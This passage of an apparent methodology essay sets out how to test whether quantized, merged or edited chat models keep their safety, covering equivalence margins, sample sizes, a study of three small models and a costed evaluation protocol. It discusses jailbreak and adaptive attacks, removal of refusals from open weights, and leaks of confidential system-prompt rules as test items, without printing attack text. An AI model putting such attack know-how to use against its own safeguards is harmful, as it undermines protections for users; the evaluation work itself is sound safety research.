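An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that safety survived. Researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest shift they would consider negligible. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the shift and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% significance level, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out a gain larger than the margin.

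With 100 prompts and 10% churn, the standard error is about √(0.10 ÷ 100), or 3.2 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 5.2 points, either way. The evaluation therefore could not have supported a claim that the shift is within a 5-point margin, even if the measured shift were zero.

To have an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero, researchers need roughly

n = churn × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ margin²

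The value 1.282 allows a 10% chance of missing the margin on each side, or 20% in total. With 10% churn and a 5-point margin, n is about 340. The table gives rounded results for other cases.

| Label churn | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 prompts | 480 prompts | 1,070 prompts |
| 10% | 340 prompts | 950 prompts | 2,140 prompts |
| 20% | 690 prompts | 1,900 prompts | 4,280 prompts |

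Singh publishes similar tables for accuracy tests but uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives about 250 prompts for the 10% and 5-point case. With that many, the chance of passing both one-sided tests is only about 60%. However, 250 is the right number if the goal is only to rule out a loss of safety, which takes a single one-sided test and allows any gain. Using both tests is more informative for a compressed model, because a large drop in harmful compliance can also be a sign of damage.

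The claim is harder to support if the modified model really is slightly less safe. If the true loss is two points, the test has to distinguish two points from five, so it needs about 680 prompts instead of 340.

The margin also has to suit the original model's compliance rate. A 5-point margin is fairly strict for a model that complies with 40% of a prompt set, but a model that complies with 2% could more than triple its rate and stay within it. With a 1-point margin and 2% churn, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,700 prompts.

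With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's responses to 50 of 520 AdvBench prompts changed from safe to harmful, and 44 changed from harmful to safe. The net increase in harmful responses is 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from about −1.9 to +4.2, so the model would pass a test that allows a 5-point margin.

That margin, though, was chosen after the results came in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats such a margin only as a bound on the changes the data rule out, and reserves the word "equivalent" for margins set in advance. Otherwise, researchers could calculate the interval and then pick a margin just wide enough to contain it.

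A difference can also be significant and still lie within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

Few claims about compressed models meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims of equivalent accuracy in method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. In public test results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and a task, churn was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy did not change at all in 145 pairings, but individual answers changed in 128 of those.

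The formulas only work if some labels change. If both models refuse all 100 prompts, the measured churn and its standard error are both zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true failure rate of 3% would refuse all 100 about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n prompts with no failures is about 3 ÷ n. The limit is about 3% for 100 prompts, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts.

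Researchers can save work by dropping prompts whose scores are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Without those questions, the test still included 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by an 8-bit cache. In a safety test, though, this method would remove the requests that the original model refuses most firmly, and losing those refusals would be especially worrying. Dropping prompts also makes the shift look larger. If half the prompts remain and include all the flips, a 5-point shift becomes a 10-point shift, so the margin has to double too.

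### Kaya's study of three chat models

Kaya applied most of these ideas to Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in November 2026. Kaya fixed the main tests, the decision rules and a margin of 5 points before obtaining the data they concerned. The plan is recorded in dated entries in a private code repository, so outsiders have to ask to see the entries.

The study includes 8-bit copies as a control alongside the 4-bit copies. An 8-bit copy assigns almost the same probability to ordinary text as the original model does, so any change in its labels shows how much labels change under a nearly harmless disturbance. The table gives the results of the forced-opening test.

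| Model | 8-bit: labels changed | 8-bit: shift (points) | 4-bit: labels changed | 4-bit: shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit copies changed between 3% and 10% of the labels, but no rate clearly changed. By the formula above, all three 90% intervals lie within the 5-point margin, which is stronger evidence that the rates held steady than a lack of significance. Regenerating 100 replies with the same weights gave identical text for both models that Kaya checked, so unstable software didn't cause the label changes. Small numerical differences from the 8-bit conversion probably changed an early token in borderline replies.

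Churn is also a poor indicator of shift in the 4-bit results, where Llama had the most changed labels but no shift. Random sampling would produce most of that churn anyway. Two sampled runs of the original Llama model disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for a run of the original and a run of its 4-bit copy.

Qwen2.5-3B is the only model with a significant shift in this test. Kaya checked the shift by labeling pairs of replies without knowing which model had written which. Among the 101 pairs where the judge had given the two replies different labels, Kaya found that only the 4-bit copy's reply was harmful in 34 and only the original's was in 9. This strongly supports the direction of the change.

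The shift is 19.4 points by the human labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is so wide because Kaya labeled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found no harm, so each labeled pair stands for about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The split pairs contribute only (34 − 9) ÷ 562, or 4.4 points, and about five of the 25 pairs account for nearly all of the remaining 15. The judge does seem to miss a lot of harm, but the human estimate is too imprecise to replace the judge's estimate of 6.2 points.

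On the 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, Llama's 4-bit copy complied 10.3 points less often than the original. Replies changed from harmful to safe on 54 prompts and from safe to harmful on 13. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change. The 4-bit copy's drop was the same size with replies up to three times as long, and it was 5.0 points on SORRY-Bench.

The copy refused 15.2% of 210 harmless prompts in the same style, up from 9.5% for the original. If every unfulfilled jailbreak counts as a refusal, the discrimination measure d′ was 1.44 for the original and 1.42 for the copy, so nearly all of the change was in the threshold for refusing. The rise in over-refusal needs replication because the comparison was not preregistered and involved 22 changed labels. On XSTest's plainly worded safe prompts, the copy refused about as often as the original.

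### Testing with artificial rounding errors

Kaya's artificial rounding errors test whether any weight change of the same size would have had the same effect. The first row of the table repeats the rounding errors from the four-weight example at the start, and the other rows show how each control changes them.

| Error added to the weights | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
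| Real | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Mirrored | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Shuffled | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Gaussian (random, same overall size) | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Scaled by half | 0.045 | −0.04 | −0.035 | 0.02 |

The measured shifts, in percentage points, show that the mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions of the error do not all move a model in the same direction as the real error. They should if only the size of the error mattered.

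| Error | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Scaled by half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and both averages are compatible with zero. Neither mirrored result is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real result.

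Comparing the real and mirrored errors separates the effect of an error's pattern from any effect that is the same in both directions:

part that reverses with the error = (real shift − mirrored shift) ÷ 2

part that does not reverse = (real shift + mirrored shift) ÷ 2

For Llama, these are −7.0 and −3.3 points. Most of its shift therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, but up to a third may be a general response to disturbance. The shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, which also suggests that part of the shift may be a general response. With only three shuffles, this could be chance.

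Both shifts therefore depend on the specific rounding errors, but random errors can also do harm. One Gaussian version made Llama comply 6.5 points more often, with an interval that excludes zero. The average shift over many random errors may be zero, but a user runs only one build and gets the shift of that build.

The bit count is a poor guide for other formats too. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's jailbreak rate by 4.8 points under the forced opening but barely changed Llama's. Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format did not shift either model's rate significantly, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. All of these shifts are far smaller than the largest losses Kadadekar found.

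Kaya also looked for the cause inside the models. Under the forced opening, the 4-bit Qwen model's activations moved away from refusal along the refusal direction, as expected. But the activations of one Gaussian version moved nearly as far, even though its behavior did not change significantly. Measuring that movement would therefore not have identified the versions whose behavior changed.

### What limits these results

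All three models have only 3 or 4 billion weights and come from two developers, so the results don't show how often larger models shift, or in which direction. Kaya was the only person to label replies, and saw the two replies to each prompt side by side. Only the forced-opening test has human labels, so the Llama result depends on automatic scorers, although Llama Guard, which defines harm differently, also measured a drop (7.2 points).

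Most replies stopped at the 128-token limit. Kaya tested a limit of 384 on 150 prompts in each setting and found shifts in the same direction. But a reply that is harmless for its first 384 tokens can still become harmful later, and users rarely cut replies off that early.

The study's early results show how a small sample can mislead. Kaya rebuilt the 4-bit Qwen model by adding its rounding error to the full-precision weights, which should have reproduced the shift. On the first 150 prompts, the rebuilt model's shift was only +0.7 points, compared with +4.7 for the real 4-bit model. On all 562 prompts, it was +4.8, close to the real model's +6.2.

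### Why some decisions flip and others do not

One explanation uses a decision's margin, which is how far the model's preferred option is ahead of the alternative. (This is a property of the model and has nothing to do with the equivalence margin.) For refusal, let m be the model's score for refusing minus its score for answering, so that it refuses when m is positive. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantization changes margins roughly as

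m′ ≈ c·m + b

where c is usually below 1, so that margins shrink, and b moves all of them up or down. (This b is unrelated to the count of prompts that turned harmful.) They report that the fitted formula predicts how many decisions flip in 16 language models.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, instead finds that quantization adds random errors that average about zero. An invented example with four prompts shows why the difference matters.

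| Original margin | Shrunk by half | Lowered by 1 | Random error of +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 (refuses) | +2.0 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| +0.5 (refuses) | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 (answers) | −0.25 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| −4.0 (answers) | −2.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| **Decisions that flip** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Net change in refusals** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Lowering every margin shifts results in one direction, while random errors flip individual results in both directions and cancel out overall. Shrinking the margins proportionally doesn't flip any results by itself, because half of a positive margin is still positive.

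*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on an encoder, a model that makes decisions directly instead of writing text. At 4 bits, the scale of its margins hardly changed (c was 1.01), but the margins shifted down by 0.43. At 3 bits they shifted down by 1.23, and random error increased at each step. Kaya's results also look like a mixture of a shift and random error. The 8-bit copies' labels changed in both directions, as random errors would cause. Llama's 4-bit shift grew as the error grew and tended to reverse when the error changed sign, as a change in b would.

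Shrinking margins would be the hardest change to detect. A model that always picks its most probable token would still give the same refusals, but random sampling or a mild jailbreak could overturn them more easily. Sampling several replies per prompt would help reveal this, because the labels for the same prompt would vary more. Kaya sampled three replies per prompt and found that the average variance of a prompt's label rose from 0.075 to 0.103 in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's rose only from 0.091 to 0.101, which could be chance. Shrinking margins could explain Qwen's increase, but so could its higher rate of harmful replies.

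## What a minimal credible evaluation would contain

Most of the safeguards described so far need little computing power, and some need no new replies. The protocol below combines them for a paper that compresses, merges or edits a chat model with about 7 billion weights. It uses an equivalence margin of 5 points. With Kaya's 4-bit Llama, labels changed on about 17% of jailbreak prompts and 10% of harmless prompts in the same style, so the prompt counts assume 17% churn for jailbreaks and 10% for everything else.

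| Part of the protocol | Prompts per build | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The released file and its own original, with the same template and decoding | All | A software difference that looks like a loss of safety |
| Plain harmful requests that the original sometimes answers | 450 | A set so easy that no loss can show |
| Jailbreak prompts, or an attack with the same budget for both models | 800 | Refusals that survive only plain requests |
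| Harmless look-alikes | 460 | A model that seems safer because it refuses more of everything |
| Two held-out harms, at least one unrelated to refusal | 500 each | Damage outside the harms that the method was built around |
| Capability questions | 1,000 | A broken model that passes as a safe one |
| An 8-bit copy of the original as a control | All | Ordinary label changes that look like an effect |
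| Two scorers, a coherence check and blind human labels | About 750 replies for people to read | A scorer that reacts to style |
| Paired shifts with intervals, and a margin fixed beforehand | None | A small test that finds "no significant difference" |

### Running the tests

The build under test should be the file that people will download, and its original should run in the same program. Kaya tested GGUF builds and therefore converted the 16-bit original to GGUF as well. Kaya also sent the prompts as token IDs, so that the two programs could not format them differently. The original ran in both programs, and its rates did not differ significantly between them, which makes it unlikely that the choice of program caused the shifts.

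Researchers should run the original model first. If it answers fewer than about 5% of the plain harmful requests, they need a harder set. SORRY-Bench, with 450 prompts, is hard enough for many small models. For popular models, someone has often already published a copy with the refusals removed. Running that copy on the plain and jailbreak sets takes 1,250 more replies and shows whether those sets can detect a loss of safety.

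For the jailbreak test, a fixed collection such as WildJailbreak gives the most precise comparison for a given budget. An adaptive attack is closer to what a persistent user would do, but 20 tries at each of 100 requests takes up to 2,000 replies per build, plus the attacking model's text. If 20% of the labels changed between builds, 100 requests would be too few to reliably support a margin below about 13 points. If the budget covers both, a paper should use the fixed set to measure the shift and the attack to look for failures that the fixed set missed.

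The two held-out harms could be revealing a confidential rule from the system prompt and endorsing a stereotype while continuing an article. If the method used either for calibration, the researchers should replace that harm with another.

The two scorers should be of different kinds, and the paper should report each one's shift separately. On 100 replies that Ma and colleagues labeled by hand, the HarmBench classifier alone matched the hand labels with a kappa of 0.78, while their rule that both classifiers must agree had a kappa of 0.66. Requiring a weaker scorer to agree can therefore make the automatic labels worse.

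Researchers should also decide in advance what they will do if a scorer disagrees with people. Kaya set a minimum kappa of 0.60 for the forced-opening test. The judge model's agreement with people was below that for two of the three models, so Kaya used the human labels as the main result for those two. Those labels gave a very wide interval, with each sampled pair representing 16 prompts. To avoid that, people in this protocol label every jailbreak pair whose label changed (about 136) and 160 of the others, so each sampled pair represents about four prompts. They also check 20 changed pairs from each of the other four safety tests. People see the replies one at a time, in random order and without the build's name, so that they don't judge one reply by contrast with the other.

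Capability scores should appear beside the safety scores, and checking them first saves work. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity on ordinary replies more than ten thousand times the original model's, so Kaya excluded it from every analysis. Without that check, a build this broken could appear very safe, as did the heavily pruned models that Xu, Gupta and colleagues tested for toxicity.

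The 8-bit control is useful for merging and editing papers too, and Kaya recommends it for comparing a model with any variant of itself.

### What it would cost

The protocol needs 3,710 replies from each of three builds (the original, the modified model and the 8-bit control), or 11,130 in total. The estimates below assume that one data-center graphics processor (GPU) generates 1,000 tokens per second across many simultaneous replies, processes 5,000 per second when scoring, and rents for $3 an hour.

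| Task | Amount | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing replies | 11,130 replies of 500 tokens | 1.5 GPU-hours | $5 |
| Scoring, three passes | 8,130 safety replies, 1,000 tokens read per pass | 1.4 GPU-hours | $4 |
| Failed and repeated runs | Twice the work above | 5.8 GPU-hours | $17 |
| Human labels | 900, at one minute each and $30 an hour | 15 hours | $450 |

About 150 of the 900 labels come from a second person relabeling replies to measure agreement. The total cost is a little under $500. For comparison, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report that their full audit of cache compression takes about 35 GPU-minutes.

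Even if the assumed computing speeds are five times too high, GPU time would cost only about $130. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, generating the output would take about ten times as long. The largest cost missing from the table is probably the researchers' time, perhaps several days to set up the tests and read the output.

### Two tiers, and the wording each supports

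Researchers who can't do all of this could run a smaller evaluation. They would send 450 plain harmful requests and XSTest's 250 safe prompts to both the original and the modified model, producing 1,400 replies. They would use one scorer and a coherence check, and have someone read 100 of the replies, starting with pairs whose labels differ between the two models. On the assumptions above, this takes about 20 minutes of computing and two hours of reading.

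The smaller tier keeps the paired comparison and the check for over-refusal. It leaves out jailbreaks, held-out harms and the 8-bit control, so it can't support a general statement about safety.

| What the researchers did | Wording that the results could support |
|---|---|
| No safety test | "We did not test whether safety was retained." |
| Smaller tier, with the interval inside the margin | "Refusal on this set was unchanged, to within 5 points." |
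| Full protocol on one build, with every test passed | "This build retained its original's safety on these five tests, to within 5 points." |
| Full protocol on several builds of several models | "The method retained safety in the models we tested." |

The last row needs more than one build per model because different calibration samples or training seeds can give different results. Testing three builds from each of three models, along with their originals and controls, would take about 56,000 replies and around 45 GPU-hours, or $130. Having people label replies from only one build per model would take another 45 hours of their time.

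The word "safety" in the third row still needs the list of tests next to it, because without the list a result on five tests reads as a claim about every harm. An abstract can shorten the list to, for example, "on refusal, jailbreak, over-refusal, confidentiality and stereotype tests".

### Correcting for several tests

A paper that runs five tests at the 5% significance level has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95⁵, if the tests are independent). Holm's method reduces that risk. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. They stop at the first product above 0.05 and treat that test and all later ones as not significant.

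One of Kaya's controls shows why an evaluation should correct for multiple comparisons. An 8-bit GGUF copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 2.8 percentage points fewer jailbreak prompts than the original (p = 0.027). Tested alone, this nearly harmless change would count as having a significant effect. But the p-value was the smallest of four in its group, so Holm's method multiplies it by four, giving 0.11. A different 8-bit copy of the same model showed no significant shift on the same prompts, so the first result may well have been chance.

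The correction applies to claims that something changed. A claim that a build passed every test doesn't need it, because a single failure makes the claim false, but it does need more prompts. If each of five independent tests had an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the model would pass all five only 33% of the time. With the protocol's prompt counts and assumed churn, an unchanged model would pass all five about 80% of the time. That figure assumes that the four harm tests only have to rule out an increase in harm, while the over-refusal test has to rule out a change in either direction.

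None of this works if researchers choose the tests after seeing the results, so they need to record the tests and margins, with a date, before the first result. A public registry is better than a private file because readers can check it without asking for access.

### A report card for an imagined 4-bit build

Every number in this example is invented. A paper proposes a new 4-bit quantizer and applies it to a 7-billion-weight chat model. Rows 1, 2, 4 and 5 give the share of harmful outcomes, and row 3 gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

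| Test (prompts) | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit shift (points) | Churn | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (450) | 16.0% | 16.2% | 17.3% | +1.3 | 9.3% | −1.0 to +3.7 | Within margin |
| Jailbreaks (800) | 38.0% | 37.5% | 44.0% | +6.0 | 17.0% | +3.6 to +8.4 | Less safe |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (460) | 12.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | −2.2 | 9.6% | −4.5 to +0.2 | Within margin |
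| Confidential rule revealed (500) | 8.0% | 8.4% | 10.8% | +2.8 | 9.6% | +0.5 to +5.1 | Unresolved |
| Stereotype endorsed (500) | 24.0% | 23.8% | 24.6% | +0.6 | 9.8% | −1.7 to +2.9 | Within margin |

The 4-bit build answered 69.8% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 71.0% for the original. Under 1% of the 4-bit build's replies were incoherent. Jailbreak compliance rose by 7.1 points as measured by the second scorer, and by 6.6 points as measured by the human labels (90% interval about 3 to 11).

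The jailbreak result shows a clear loss of safety. Of the 136 labels that changed, 92 turned harmful and 44 turned safe, and the p-value stays below 0.001 after Holm's correction. The 8-bit copy's result barely changed, so the test software or ordinary instability is unlikely to be the cause. The build also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, which could be chance but would fit a model that has become more willing to answer in general.

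The confidentiality test doesn't establish whether the model lost or retained safety. The p-value is 0.06 before correction and 0.24 after, and the interval extends just past the margin. If the true rise is 2.8 points, the researchers would need a new set of about 1,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rise.

This card would support this sentence in an abstract: "The 4-bit build answered plain harmful requests at a rate within 5 points of the original's, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts was 6 points higher." It would not support "safety was retained" or "safety was largely preserved". The average shift across the four harm tests is 2.7 points, so a paper that averaged them could have reported a pass.

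Mixed results can still favor a new method. If the best rival quantizer raised jailbreak compliance by 12 points on the same prompts, the new quantizer's smaller increase would be a real improvement, and the paper could report it as one.

### How this compares with existing guidance

Kaya's study comes closest to the full protocol. It uses paired shifts, a margin, an 8-bit control, a correction for multiple tests and blind labels. But it measures capability only by the likelihood that each build assigns to the original's replies, and it doesn't test a held-out harm unrelated to refusal. Ma and colleagues report capability beside every safety score and attack both the original and merged models, but they use 50 requests per attack and set no margin.

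Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing everything that determines a label: the scorer's exact version and settings, its instructions, any examples, the threshold and the rule for combining scores. They also recommend rechecking automated scorers as models change, since newer models give longer, more hedged replies. They argue that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act require evaluations without defining valid evidence, which leaves developers free to choose the prompts and scorers that support their claims.

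Official advice on testing includes some of the same recommendations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every version of a model, avoid tests that are too easy or too hard, check statistical power, and validate automated scoring against human judgments. But it mainly covers capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of similar voluntary practices. It has also published statistical models for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark scores.

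The nearest official rule about comparing two models is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code lets a developer skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already counts as safe. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
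- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference, including in the model's safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The Code gives no number for the negligible margin, though it calls for a safety margin wide enough for measurement error. The second condition also seems to concern dangerous capabilities, since a lower score counts as safer. A 4-bit copy could meet that condition just by being slightly less capable. Any loss of refusal would have to be considered under the third condition, and a developer who hadn't measured refusal might not know about the loss.

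Under the Code, if a deliberate change materially undermines the earlier case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed model. The examples of such changes include further training and more computing power at the time of use, but not compression. The Code also calls for developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaks.

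Few people who publish compressed or merged models have to follow any of this. The European Commission says the safety chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to its *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Rounding or averaging weights uses a tiny fraction of that.

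The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behavior has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) list pruning and quantization among the changes that affect behavior. They consider comparing two models by their broad capabilities or by their answers to individual questions, and prefer the first for deciding whether a modified model counts as new. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave that problem to later work. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

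### Objections

Evaluating one version takes modest money and labor, but the total adds up for a paper that compares many. Running the safety and capability tests on all 52 versions in the *SafeMERGE* paper would take about 150 GPU-hours, or $450, including failed and repeated runs. Having people label replies from every version would take an unreasonable 780 hours. The researchers could run the smaller tier on every version and save the full protocol for the one they recommend. They would need separate prompts for the final test. Otherwise, they would choose the winner partly for its luck on the test set.

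A 5-point margin is arbitrary, and a different margin could turn a pass into a failure. If researchers publish the interval, readers can apply their own margin. Researchers can also tie the margin to something concrete, such as how much safety the model could lose, measured by comparing it with the copy with its refusals removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was about 30 points on OpenSafetyMini but only 10 on XSafety, so a 5-point margin would allow the loss of a sixth of the measured protection on the first set and half on the second.

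Another way to choose the margin is to count the additional harmful answers it would allow. If a service receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, a margin of 5 percentage points allows up to 50 more a day. A company might reasonably accept that increase if the answers are rude jokes, but not if they are instructions that could kill someone.

Developers may also have trained their models on public test prompts. A paired comparison removes part of this problem, because the original and its modified copy have seen the same prompts. But a model may refuse familiar prompts more firmly than new ones, and an intervention could then weaken only the refusals that the public set doesn't test. A researcher can write 100 new prompts, keep them private and check whether they show a similar shift. With 10% churn, a set that small can reliably rule out only shifts of about 9 points or more, so it can't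 replace the public set.

Shared private tests would be a better long-term answer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new US program that tests models on data they haven't seen. The program will begin with models that handle both images and text, so it is of little use yet for papers on compressed chat models.

The protocol tests whether an ordinary change accidentally made the model easier to misuse. For a company that serves the model and keeps control of the weights, the result matters whenever a user tries a known jailbreak. It doesn't guarantee resistance to new attacks, so the wording in the tiers specifies the tests. No finite set of prompts can show that a determined attacker will fail, even against the original model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals directly.

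A strict standard would burden small groups most and could push them out of the field or encourage them to say nothing about safety. A paper that makes no safety claim should therefore be allowed to state that it did not test safety. The full protocol is also feasible for very small teams. Kaya worked alone, used models with 3 or 4 billion weights and labeled 800 replies.

Sharing results would reduce the work further. Kaya published every label with its prompt's number and withheld the replies to harmful prompts, so others can recalculate the shifts and churn without seeing dangerous text. If developers published such labels for their original models, with the exact template, settings and scorer, a small group could run the full evaluation on only its modified copy. It would first have to rerun perhaps 100 prompts on the original to confirm that its setup gives the same labels.
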